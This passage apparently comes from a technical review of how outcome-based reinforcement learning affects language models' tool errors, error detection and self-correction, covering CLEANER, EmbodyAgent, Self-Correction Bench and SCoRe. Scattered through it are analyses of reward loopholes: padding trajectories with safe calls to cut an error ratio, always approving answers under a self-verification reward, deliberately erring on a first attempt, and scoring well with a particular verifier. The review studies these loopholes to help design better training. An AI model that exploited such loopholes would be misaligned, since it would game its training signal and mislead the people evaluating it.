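Filters can also favour the wrong trajectories. Shang and colleagues tried a stricter rule that also favoured correct trajectories with little repeated text, and the model's scores got worse. They found that the rule was removing some trajectories in which the model had made two similar tool calls with different inputs to check a result. The error ratio may also have a loophole, because extra calls that are certain to work will lower it. For example, adding eight successful calls to a trajectory with one failure in two calls lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.1.

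### Penalties for failed calls

Shang and colleagues decided against the more obvious remedy of reducing the reward whenever code fails. They also decided against scoring individual steps, because both kinds of reward need careful tuning and models learn to exploit them. Early in training, when the model can't yet reason well, a penalty for errors can also discourage it from experimenting with code at all.

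Experiments with penalties for faulty code have had mixed results. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) gave a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, and subtracted 0.5 if the response contained code that failed to run. The penalty did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They suspect that it encouraged very simple programs, which rarely crash but also can't solve hard problems. The share of code that ran increased during training even without the penalty. However, their default setup allowed only one run of code per response, so the model had little opportunity to repair faulty code.

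A gentler penalty did better in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which took points off only when every program in a response failed. With a penalty of 0.1, another 1.5-billion-parameter model peaked at 43.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 37.9% without the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, accuracy jumped to 41.4% and then dropped sharply, but that run started from a different checkpoint, which makes the two penalties harder to compare. Peak scores are also noisy because the AIME has only 30 problems a year.

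Under the first rule, the trajectory that fixes its bug on the fourth run earns 0.5, while a correct answer that uses no code earns 1. Under the second, the trajectory that fixes its bug also earns 1, because at least one of its programs ran. The second rule therefore penalizes a model for never getting its code to work, but not for making a mistake and fixing it.

Another option is to penalize the failed call instead of the whole response. *CodeDance* (2025) gives each turn −0.5 if its code fails, plus a discounted share of the penalties from later turns. In a run of three failures followed by a fix, the first failure gets the lowest score and the fix gets zero, so the update can make a faulty program less likely even when the trajectory succeeds.

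### Replacing a failed call with its fix

*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) edits the trajectory to remove the mistake. When a program fails, the software shows the model the error message and lets it try again, up to three times. If one of the new programs runs, the software replaces the faulty program and its error message with the working program. The model then continues from this cleaned history.

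The replacement code has to fit the reasoning before it. The software uses a standard text-comparison tool to score the similarity of the two programs from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.5, it treats the error as something like a typo in a sound plan, so it keeps the original reasoning and swaps only the code. Xu and colleagues call this a shallow replacement. If the score is lower, the model has probably changed its approach, and the old reasoning would no longer match the new program. The software then makes a deep replacement, which replaces both the reasoning and the code with what the model wrote after seeing the error. The new reasoning could still refer to an error that is no longer in the history.

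The model wrote the fix after seeing the error message, and might have been unlikely to write it otherwise. The trainer therefore recalculates the probability of each replaced token given the cleaned history before it updates the weights. If the attempt succeeds, the update makes the model more likely to write on its first try a program that it originally wrote only on its second or third. This helps even where the model would never have produced the right program at that point, a case where ordinary policy gradients can't help. However, the update no longer follows the gradient of average reward, because the model would not have produced these trajectories by itself.

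Cleaning also differs from filtering because it never directly penalises a repaired error. GRPO-RoC leaves errors in the failed attempts, where they get a negative advantage. CLEANER removes repaired errors from successes and failures alike, so the faulty program becomes less likely only because the fix becomes more likely in its place.

Xu and colleagues compared CLEANER with a baseline that kept the errors but used the same settings and algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO. Both runs trained Qwen3-4B for 250 steps. CLEANER's main results come from tests with the rollback mechanism on, so the model also had its retries and clean history at test time. A separate test turned the mechanism off. The table shows percentage accuracy. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

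| Model and test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 26.6 |
| CLEANER, rollback on | 72.7 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 26.8 |
| CLEANER, rollback off | 72.1 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 26.6 |

The last row is the fairer comparison, and it still favours CLEANER by about five points on each AIME and three on GPQA. The programming score is the same as the baseline's, which is odd for a method that is supposed to improve code. (On the full LiveCodeBench set, with rollback on, CLEANER scored 54.9 and the baseline 49.5.)

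The size of the gain also depends on the learning rate. When Xu and colleagues halved it, the baseline reached 63.3% on the 2025 AIME and CLEANER reached 64.2%. The baseline's best score on that test is therefore only 1.3 points below CLEANER's score with rollback off. At the lower rate, CLEANER still led by about four points on the 2024 AIME.

They also switched CLEANER on partway through a baseline run, at step 200, when the model was averaging 0.6 failed calls per trajectory. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME and 1.0 on the 2025 AIME, but did not reach that of a model trained with cleaning from the start. Failed calls in the trajectories also dropped quickly, but we can conclude little from this drop alone because CLEANER removes failed calls from the trajectories.

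CLEANER uses less compute than oversampling. Generating attempts usually takes more than 80% of the running time in this kind of training, and GRPO-RoC doubles the number of attempts. CLEANER generates extra text only when a program fails.

Since CLEANER produces pairs of faulty and working programs, Xu and colleagues tried using the faulty ones as negative examples. They added a training objective, applied only to the tokens of the tool call, that raised the probability of the working program and lowered that of the faulty one. The model became slightly better at repairing pieces of code, but its success on complex problems did not improve, and training eventually collapsed. They think this happened because the error often starts in the reasoning before the call, so penalising the code alone leaves the bad plan in place and may teach the model to avoid complicated programs. Li, Zou and Liu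 had the same worry about penalising whole responses. The result is evidence against the assumption that a penalty is safe as long as it applies only to the failed call.

### A surge of runtime errors

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *EmbodyAgent* that errors increased during training even though the reward penalised them. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that can process images, to control a simulated robot arm by writing Python programs. The model completed the task in 14 of 100 test episodes after learning to imitate a stronger model, and in 84 after 64 rounds of reinforcement learning.

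In rounds 11 to 20, fewer than 5 of the 100 test episodes had runtime errors. The number rose sharply from round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 in rounds 24 to 32. The success rate kept rising until round 26, so anyone watching only that would have thought training was going well. It then fell from 40% to 34%. With 100 episodes, that drop could be chance, but the increase in errors is far too large to be.

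Dai and colleagues read the transcripts and describe a feedback loop. When a program crashes, its traceback (the interpreter's account of what went wrong) enters the history. The model writes its next program with the traceback in context, and often makes another error. Some of these episodes still succeed after several crashes, and their positive advantage reinforces all the programs that crashed along the way. The next round of training starts with a model that is more likely to write programs that crash, so its histories contain more tracebacks. Past errors in the context may also make new ones more likely, independently of reward.

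The reward was supposed to discourage this. If $k$ is the number of programs in an episode that raised an error, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05\,k & \text{if the episode succeeds} \\ -0.05\,k & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

with a floor of −1 and a flat −0.2 for episodes that fail almost immediately. During training, the software also stopped an episode after four errors. A success therefore always earns at least 0.8, and a failure never earns more than 0.

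The gap in reward between successes and failures largely determines the advantages. Suppose a group of eight episodes has three successes with no errors, one success with three errors, and four failures with no errors. Their rewards are 1, 0.85 and 0, which give advantages of +1.00, +0.71 and −0.93. The penalty therefore removes less than a third of the reinforcement for the success with errors.

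If at least two of the eight episodes fail, every success gets a positive advantage. Even a success with four errors earns 0.8, and the group's mean reward can then be at most 0.725. At the time of the surge, the model was succeeding in about 40% of test episodes, so a typical group probably had four or five failures. The penalty could give a success a negative advantage only in groups with a single failure. The trainer discarded groups in which all eight episodes succeeded, which removed the comparisons that would have shown most clearly that a success without errors is better than one with errors.

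This explains why the penalty was weak, but not why errors became more common. Failed episodes that contained errors got a negative advantage, and the penalty made it slightly more negative. The average update would favour crashing only if programs that crashed did better than the alternatives the model could have sampled at the same point. They may have done better because a crash doesn't undo what the program has already done. A program that moved the arm to the right place and then crashed on its last line may have been more useful than a cautious one that ran without crashing. Comparing the success rates of training episodes with and without errors would help to test this.

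The test conditions may have made the surge look worse. Training episodes ended after four errors, but test episodes continued until the model stopped or ran out of steps, calls or time. The model therefore had no training in how to recover once its history contained five or more tracebacks.

Errors eventually declined, appearing in 14 of every 100 episodes by round 64. Dai and colleagues credit the penalty and the safeguards, including the four-error limit and a rule that replaced failed episodes whose histories were extremely long. But all of these had been in place since round 1 and had not prevented the surge, so something else must have changed, even if the penalty then helped. It may have been the success rate. As more episodes succeeded, more groups would have had only one failure, and in those groups the penalty can make a successful episode with errors score below average.

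Errors may also have declined because fewer episodes failed. At the height of the surge, the number of episodes with runtime errors roughly equaled the number that failed. At round 64, 14 episodes had runtime errors and 16 failed. The model was failing much less often by then, but if the episodes with errors were mostly the ones that failed, most failures still involved a runtime error.

All of these results come from one training run with one random seed. A second run might not show a surge, or might not recover from one. An earlier spike in errors, at rounds 6 and 7, disappeared immediately. Dai and colleagues also tested the model on the same 100 starting positions after every round and reported the best result, so 84 may be slightly too high.

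### Less practice at recovery

A trajectory that contains a crash and a successful fix is a useful example of revision for a model to learn from. Filtering and cleaning both remove such trajectories or make them rarer, so they could reduce errors while also weakening the model's ability to recover from them.

For filtering, the size of the loss follows from the earlier algebra. Consider the point just after a crash, where the model can try a good fix or a bad one. Let $p$ be the success rate on the problem, and suppose the filter keeps successes that contain a crash at a fraction $s$ of the rate at which it keeps failures. The expected push towards the better fix is then

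$$p + s\,(1-p)$$

times what it would be under plain GRPO. If the filter removes every success with a crash ($s = 0$), half of the push remains on a problem that the model solves half the time, but only a tenth remains on one that it solves 10% of the time. The push keeps its direction, because good fixes lead to fewer of the failures that remain in the update. So filtering slows down learning about repair, most of all on hard problems, but does not teach the model to repair badly.

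Cleaning gives the model no practice at reading an error message and working out what to do, except when all the retries fail. A shallow replacement removes every trace of the crash and of the model's response to it, apart from the new code. A deep replacement keeps the model's diagnosis but removes the error message that prompted it. Xu and colleagues cleaned only 70% of trajectories for Qwen2.5-7B so that the model would keep its ability to debug. This version also beat its baseline, by 4.4 points on the 2024 AIME, 3.7 on the 2025 AIME and 4.1 on GPQA. They don't compare it with a fully cleaned version of the same model, so we can't tell whether leaving 30% uncleaned was necessary or enough.

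Ordinary scores might not reveal such a loss. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models that direct a simulated robot arm, partly from starting positions where something had already gone wrong, such as an object in the wrong place. They found that high progress on tasks did not guarantee reliable execution, so they measured recovery separately. They also trained a two-billion-parameter model with rewards for each turn that reflected both progress and errors, which raised its recovery rate by about 23 percentage points. But these models chose from a few actions, such as "pick" and "place", so the results may not carry over to models that write Python.

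The papers on GRPO-RoC, CLEANER and EmbodyAgent don't report a direct test of recovery. Such a test would give the same failed calls to models trained with and without the remedy, and compare how often each one fixes the problem. Shang and colleagues show a trajectory in which their trained model misuses a mathematics library, gets an error, explains the cause, and solves the problem with a simpler check. This example shows that the model could still recover after filtering, but not how often it does. Xu and colleagues' test with rollback switched off comes closer, because the model had to deal with its own errors. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the 2024 AIME and 2.5 points on the 2025 AIME. But final accuracy depends on both how often the model's code crashes and how often the model recovers, so a model whose code crashes less could score well even if it had become worse at recovering.

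EmbodyAgent's counts have the same problem, because they show how many episodes had runtime errors but not what share of those errors the model fixed. So there is good evidence that errors persist in rewarded trajectories under plain outcome rewards, and fair evidence that filtering reduces those errors, but it is still unknown whether any of these models became worse at self-correction.

Training can avoid the trade-off, at least in principle, by ignoring the mistake and keeping the recovery. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) do this in *RS-Claw-Evolution* for small models that analyse satellite data with software tools. They argue that a small model that has seen only perfect demonstrations will fail badly when a real tool returns an error, so they collect demonstrations that include mistakes. They mask the faulty action, much as trainers mask tool outputs, so that the model doesn't learn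 to imitate it. The error message stays in the context, and the model learns from the recovery that follows. A similar rule in their reinforcement learning stage suppresses the faulty turns and protects the ones that fix them. (*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) goes further and turns each failed call into a new starting point for practising recovery.) Under the masking rule, the three copies of the buggy program in the coding example would get no weight, and the fourth version, written in response to three error messages, would get full weight.

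## Whether trained models notice their own mistakes

Outcome training could conceivably make models worse at noticing their own mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake, doesn't notice, carries on and still gets the right answer. The update then makes the model more likely to continue the same way after that mistake. Over many such trajectories, the model might learn to continue from errors instead of questioning them. If errors in the context also make further errors more likely, the damage would compound.

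Researchers have tested parts of this account. Rewarded trajectories contain many flawed steps and failed programs, and past errors can lead to new ones, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. There is much less evidence that rewarding the text after an unnoticed error weakens a model's ability to detect errors. Most of it comes from comparing models before and after outcome training, which can show that detection changed but not why.

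### When outcome rewards favour checking

If the model can tell that a step is wrong, questioning it usually leads to success more often than carrying on, so the average update favours questioning. The harder case is when right and wrong steps look alike to the model, and all it can learn is a general habit of checking. Suppose a share $e$ of steps is wrong, and checking repairs a share $\rho$ of the wrong steps and spoils a share $\delta$ of the right ones. Suppose also that the model always succeeds after a right step, and succeeds with probability $h$ after a wrong one. Checking then changes the success rate by

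$$(1-h)\,\big(e\rho - (1-e)\delta\big)$$

With the repair and break rates from the earlier example, 0.5 and 0.1, and $h = 0$, checking raises the success rate by 14 points when 40% of steps are wrong but lowers it by 4 points when only 10% are. Outcome rewards could therefore teach a model to check its work early in training and to stop later, when it makes fewer mistakes.

The variable $h$ accounts for lucky successes. If the model succeeds after half of its wrong steps, the incentive to check falls from 14 points to 7. Lucky successes therefore weaken this incentive but can't reverse it by themselves, so their effect is milder than the proposed harm.

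### The same error in two places

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognise it or because it doesn't check for it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own output. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer was 3. The model objected and gave 2 when the wrong answer was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the answer was in its own output.

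Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's output})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If the model is equally good at fixing the error wherever it notices it, the fixing rate cancels and the ratio compares only detection rates. A value of 1 means the model never corrects the error in its own output, and 0 means the error's location makes no difference.

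The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems containing mistakes that language models actually made. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. On the school problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18% of the time when it was in their own output.

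Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but didn't start doing so unprompted. "Wait" both keeps the model from ending its turn and hints that something is wrong. Every item contains an error, so we can't tell how often the same hint would make a model abandon a correct answer. The comparison with errors in a user's message may also exaggerate the problem, because a user's message always gets a reply, and the model can write a correct one by solving the problem again without noticing the error.

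Tsui attributes the blind spot to supervised training data. In five common collections of instruction data, the median example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On the school problems, the model recovered from 36% of the errors in its own output, up from 2%. It also became somewhat worse at correcting errors in the user's message, which accounts for a small part of the reduction. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

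Tsui also found a trace of the blind spot in the model's activations by averaging how they differed between the two placements of the error. Subtracting this average difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own output raised its success rate on the school problems from 2% to 31%. A random change of the same size raised it only to 3%.

Tsui's explanation competes with the one about reinforcement. Tsui argues that models don't question their own text because people and other models rarely showed them how, so the blind spot can arise without reinforcement learning. Tsui expects outcome rewards to help, since they can reinforce trajectories in which the model makes an error and recovers.

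Reasoning models, many of which have had policy-gradient training, fit this better than they fit the claim that such training harms self-correction. Their blind spots were small and sometimes negative. The clearest comparison uses one model, Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Averaged over the three sets, it recovered from 4.5% of errors in its own output without reasoning, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning, it recovered from 89.4%. Qwen3's training included GRPO, which clearly hadn't destroyed its ability to correct itself. But reasoning models have usually also learned from supervised examples full of corrections, so these results can't isolate the effect of the reward.

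Planted errors are also easier to notice than a model's own. Tsui took errors that three models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, and some of those successes may have been lucky second attempts. The models may not have known how to correct the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore shows that the location of an error matters, but it is weak evidence of how many real errors a model could catch if it checked.

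### When earlier errors stay in the context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether past errors lead to new ones. They gave models a dictionary that mapped common words to whole numbers. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first turn right almost every time.

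Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so they could handle its length, but they too became less accurate as the share of errors rose. A likely reason is that language models learn to predict text that fits its context, so a history with many errors makes another error more likely. The feedback loop of crashes in EmbodyAgent may work in a similar way.

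Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern of wrong answers. They also suggest that earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the software deleted their old reasoning, so they reasoned about each turn afresh. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since the models' reasoning didn't refer back to previous answers, and removing old turns also helped models that didn't reason. Under either explanation, the models were ignoring past errors rather than detecting them.

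Asking the models to check themselves helped less. When prompted to verify the previous total before each update, Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps did better at first, but did worse once they ran out of context. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Self-conditioning probably also occurs in practical tasks, though it is harder to identify there. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. In these cases, agents repeated an earlier mistake or built on a wrong belief about their progress. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because of a persistent cause, such as a gap in its knowledge, and the runs don't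 rule that out.

### Reflection that mostly confirms

Reasoning models often produce an answer and then keep thinking. Kang and colleagues found that over 90% of this reflection left the answer unchanged (see the section on repaired mistakes). A model should confirm an answer that is right, so this figure alone doesn't show that models miss their mistakes. Better evidence is that reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens the models wrote but improved accuracy only a little. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where there were more errors to find.

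This looks inconsistent with the small blind spots that Tsui measured in reasoning models, but the two results are compatible if planted errors are mostly ones the model wouldn't have made. When a model makes a mistake because of a misunderstanding, it will probably check its work with the same misunderstanding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which appears in both studies, recovered from about half of Tsui's planted errors but, like the others, rarely changed a wrong answer of its own to a right one.

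Outcome training doesn't seem to make reflection confirmatory. Of the eight models, four were trained with reinforcement learning and four on the outputs of stronger models, and both groups showed the same pattern. However, the second group may have learned the pattern from teachers trained on outcomes, so the comparison doesn't rule out outcome training as the cause.

Kang and colleagues also tested how reflection in supervised training data affects a model. They made six versions of the training solutions, cut off after the first through the sixth candidate answer, and trained two models on each version with the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longest versions were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better reflection for only 0.3. But the researchers had chosen solutions in which the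 correct answer appeared more than six times, so the extra text mostly confirmed answers that were already correct. It contained few corrected errors, unlike the traces that reduced the blind spot in Tsui's experiment.

### Detection before and after outcome training

The most direct test of how outcome training affects error detection is to compare the same model before and after training. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) did this with three Qwen2.5 models in *Trust, But Verify*. They trained with PPO, using settings that make each token's advantage the final reward minus the critic's estimate of that reward. A wrong step in a successful attempt therefore gets a positive advantage, much as it does under GRPO.

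To measure verification, they showed each model a problem and its own solution, and asked it to classify the solution as right, wrong, or missing a final answer in the required box. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, as reprinted in *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026). The last column is calculated from the other two. If $a$ is accuracy and $v$ is the share of correct verdicts, the model flagged at least $(v-a)/(1-a)$ of its wrong answers, and exactly that share if it accepted all its right ones.

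| Model size | Accuracy (%) | Correct verdicts (%) | Wrong answers flagged, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.1 → 24.0 | 20.2 → 26.8 | 19 → 4 |
| 3 billion | 14.1 → 32.5 | 25.3 → 35.8 | 13 → 5 |
| 7 billion | 17.5 → 41.7 | 50.5 → 46.6 | 40 → 8 |

After training, the two smaller models judged more accurately whether their own answers were correct, while the largest judged less accurately. But all three also answered correctly much more often, and a model that calls every answer correct will be right in its judgments exactly as often as in its answers. The trained models' judgments were only about 3 to 5 points more accurate than this baseline.

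The minimum share of flagged errors fell at every model size. The true share could be higher, but only if the models also rejected correct answers. The largest model would have had to reject at least 44% of its correct answers to flag as many errors after training as before. The middle-sized model would have had to reject at least 17%, so the evidence of a decline is weaker there.

This is the best sign so far that detection can get worse during outcome training, but the errors also changed. The smaller untrained models had trouble following the required format, and a missing answer box is much easier to notice than a flaw in an argument. After training, more of the remaining errors would have been plausible solutions to hard problems. A fair test would give both versions of the model the same wrong solutions.

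*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to solve problems improved its verification marginally overall and noticeably worsened it in some cases. Training the model to verify its solutions made it much better at catching and correcting errors partway through its reasoning than either the original model or the one trained only to solve problems.

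Outcome training may also make a model less likely to express uncertainty. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviews studies in which models refused far fewer questions after such training, and others in which models expressed high confidence in wrong answers. This can happen even if training doesn't reinforce any mistakes, because when a refusal and a wrong answer both receive a reward of 0, a guess can score higher than a refusal but never lower.

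A model may retain the information needed to detect an error even if it stops acting on that information. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for this information in 13 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers called probes to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random corrupted example above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 with no clear trend, while the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

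So training neither sharpened nor erased the signal. Probes like these can detect changes between checkpoints, since a similar one distinguished early from late checkpoints at the final answer with an AUROC of 0.93. However, a probe can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it. The first checkpoint came 200 steps into training, so the comparison would miss any earlier change. The rise in accuracy was also small.

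### Rewarding a model for judging itself

If outcome rewards leave detection untrained, a developer can reward it directly. Liu and colleagues did this by having the model judge some of its own solutions during training and rewarding correct verdicts. (*S²R* (2025) describes another method that uses reinforcement learning to teach self-verification, together with revision.)

For the smallest model, correct verdicts rose to an average of 74.5%, compared with 26.8% after ordinary outcome training. This overstates the improvement in judgment, because the model's answers were wrong about 76% of the time and rejecting all of them would have scored about as well. MATH500, a set of competition problems, is a better test because the model was right on 55% of them, so accepting every answer or rejecting every answer would score 55% at most. Correct verdicts there rose from 54% to 76%, which means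 that the model flagged at least 47% of its errors. Its problem-solving accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary outcome training.

Pan and colleagues had each model write its solution and verdict together and gave a single reward for both: 1 for a right answer that the model accepts, 0.5 for a right answer that it rejects, 0.25 for a wrong answer that it rejects, and 0 for a wrong answer that it accepts. On MATH500, the smallest model's verdicts were correct 81% of the time. Its only verdicts were correct and incorrect, without Liu and colleagues' extra category, so the two scores aren't quite comparable.

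Early in training, the models labelled nearly all of their answers correct. Pan and colleagues describe this as free-riding, because the reward for verdicts then rises whenever the answers improve. The models began to recognise errors only when their accuracy stopped rising quickly. The reward also favours approval. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it gives an average reward of $p$, while rejecting it gives $0.5p + 0.25(1-p)$. Accepting gives the higher reward whenever $p$ is above one third, so a model that maximises this reward will approve many answers that are more likely wrong than right.

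A proof has no final answer to check, so a trainer needs another way to judge whether a model's assessment of its own proof is accurate. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even when the flaws were obvious. When they asked their proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when a separate verifier easily found errors. The model could improve a proof when someone else pointed out the problems, so its weakness was more in finding errors than in fixing them.

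They first trained the verifier to score proofs as mathematicians had scored them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. A verifier could get the score right while inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real. When they added this check to the verifier's reward, the checking model's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

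The generator then had to write a proof and a report on it. Leaving out a requirement for the right format, its reward was

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gave itself, and $m$ is the quality of its report. Suppose the report is otherwise sound, so that $m = 1$. A complete proof that the generator recognises as complete earns 1. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits that it fails, and nothing if it claims success.

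This reward avoids most of the incentive problem that Jiang and colleagues ran into, where a model gave arbitrary first answers because they were easy to judge. A hopeless proof that the generator correctly rates 0 receives a reward of 0.24. Suppose a serious attempt has a probability $p$ of being complete and otherwise fails, and the generator judges it correctly 70% of the time. Its average reward is $0.76p + 0.168$, which is more than 0.24 if $p$ is above about 9%. On problems where the generator has almost no chance of success, submitting a hopeless proof and rating it 0 could still receive a slightly higher reward.

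After training, the generator could use its own assessments to improve its work. Shao and colleagues had it revise proofs for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. Average scores rose substantially as they allowed more attempts. The researchers also ran 32 separate series of revisions for each problem and picked the proof the generator rated highest. These proofs scored well above the average, so the self-assessments did distinguish better proofs from worse ones.

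The verifier that supplied the training reward also graded these proofs, so the generator may partly have learned to write proofs that this verifier scores highly. In separate tests graded by mathematicians, the model generated and checked many candidate proofs and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On problems it hadn't fully solved, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs.

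It is harder to say how much the reward for honesty contributed. The generator started training from the verifier's weights, so it may have inherited some skill at finding errors. Shao and colleagues don't compare it with a generator trained the same way but without the self-assessment term, and they don't report how often it approved flawed proofs before and after training.

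## How training affects revision after a mistake

In the coding example, an outcome reward reinforces the fix as well as the three faulty programs before it, so the model also gets practice at recovering. On average, this makes the fix more likely. In the earlier example of a model that repeats a bug nine times in ten, the expected push on the fix is $0.1 \times (0.9 - 0.54) = +0.036$, equal and opposite to the push on repeating the bug.

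However, the model gets less practice at repair as it improves. If 40% of first programs fail early in training and only 5% fail later, the model gets an eighth as many chances to learn repair. An error message also makes it easy to decide whether to revise, because it shows that the program has to change. When nothing reveals whether an answer is right, the model has to make that decision without help, and an outcome reward can train it not to revise.

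### Why the second attempt copied the first

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at competition mathematics problems. Between attempts, they gave it a fixed instruction to correct any error in its solution, without revealing whether there was one. Before self-correction training, the model corrected 23 wrong answers across 500 test problems but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones.

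The researchers first tried supervised training on revisions sampled from the model itself. STaR kept only the revisions that corrected a wrong answer and trained the model to imitate them. Pair-SFT paired a wrong solution with a correct one to the same problem. They also tried both methods with added examples in which the first and second answers were both right. The table includes SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method they later developed.

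| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 23 | 79 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 27 | 98 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 13 | 11 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 27 | 18 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 29 | 7 |

The supervised models mostly learned how often to change an answer, not when. Every STaR example contained a change from wrong to right, and the model trained on them changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. After examples in which both answers were right were added, the model trained with Pair-SFT never changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one, on its second attempt.

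During supervised training, the recorded mistakes also stopped matching the ones the model made. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's solutions but worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning avoids training on outdated mistakes because the model revises answers it has just written. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt for being correct, both attempts improved and the gap between them didn't grow, because the model had learned to leave its first answer unchanged. Their explanation is that the model can earn the same reward on the training problems either by improving its answer on the second attempt or by getting it right on the first and copying it. Only learning to improve an answer gives the model a revision skill that could carry over to new problems.

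Copying the first answer was probably the better strategy on average even before training. It would have given the untrained model 52.6% on the second attempt, while revising gave 41.4%. An outcome reward therefore favoured copying from the start. Once the model nearly always copies, it samples few real revisions and has little chance to discover better ones, much like the model that almost never samples a bug fix.

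### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe is designed to prevent this collapse. In the first stage, the reward depends only on the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. Repeating the first answer therefore scores no higher than the original first-attempt accuracy, and the model can only do better by revising.

In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward for being correct. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are those rewards, the second attempt also gets a bonus of

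$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer earns an extra $\alpha$, breaking a right one costs $\alpha$, and leaving correctness unchanged earns no bonus.

If this bonus also applied to the first attempt's tokens, it could encourage deliberate mistakes, like the reward for improvement discussed earlier. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns $1 + \alpha$ in total, while two right answers earn 2. There is no sign of this in the mathematics results, where first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

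Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points, from an 11.2-point loss in accuracy between attempts to a 4.4-point gain. That is a difference of 78 problems out of 500, 72 of which come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The number of wrong answers fixed rose only from 23 to 29, but there were also fewer wrong answers to fix, so the repair rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%. The model mainly learned which answers to leave alone. If it had simply repeated its first answer more often, it would have fixed fewer errors.

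The programming results are better evidence of repair. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on short Python tasks. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, without showing it any test results between attempts. When revising its answers, the model fixed 13 programs and broke 8 before the training, compared with 25 fixed and 5 broken afterward. The trained model solved two fewer problems on its first attempt, a difference too small to mean much.

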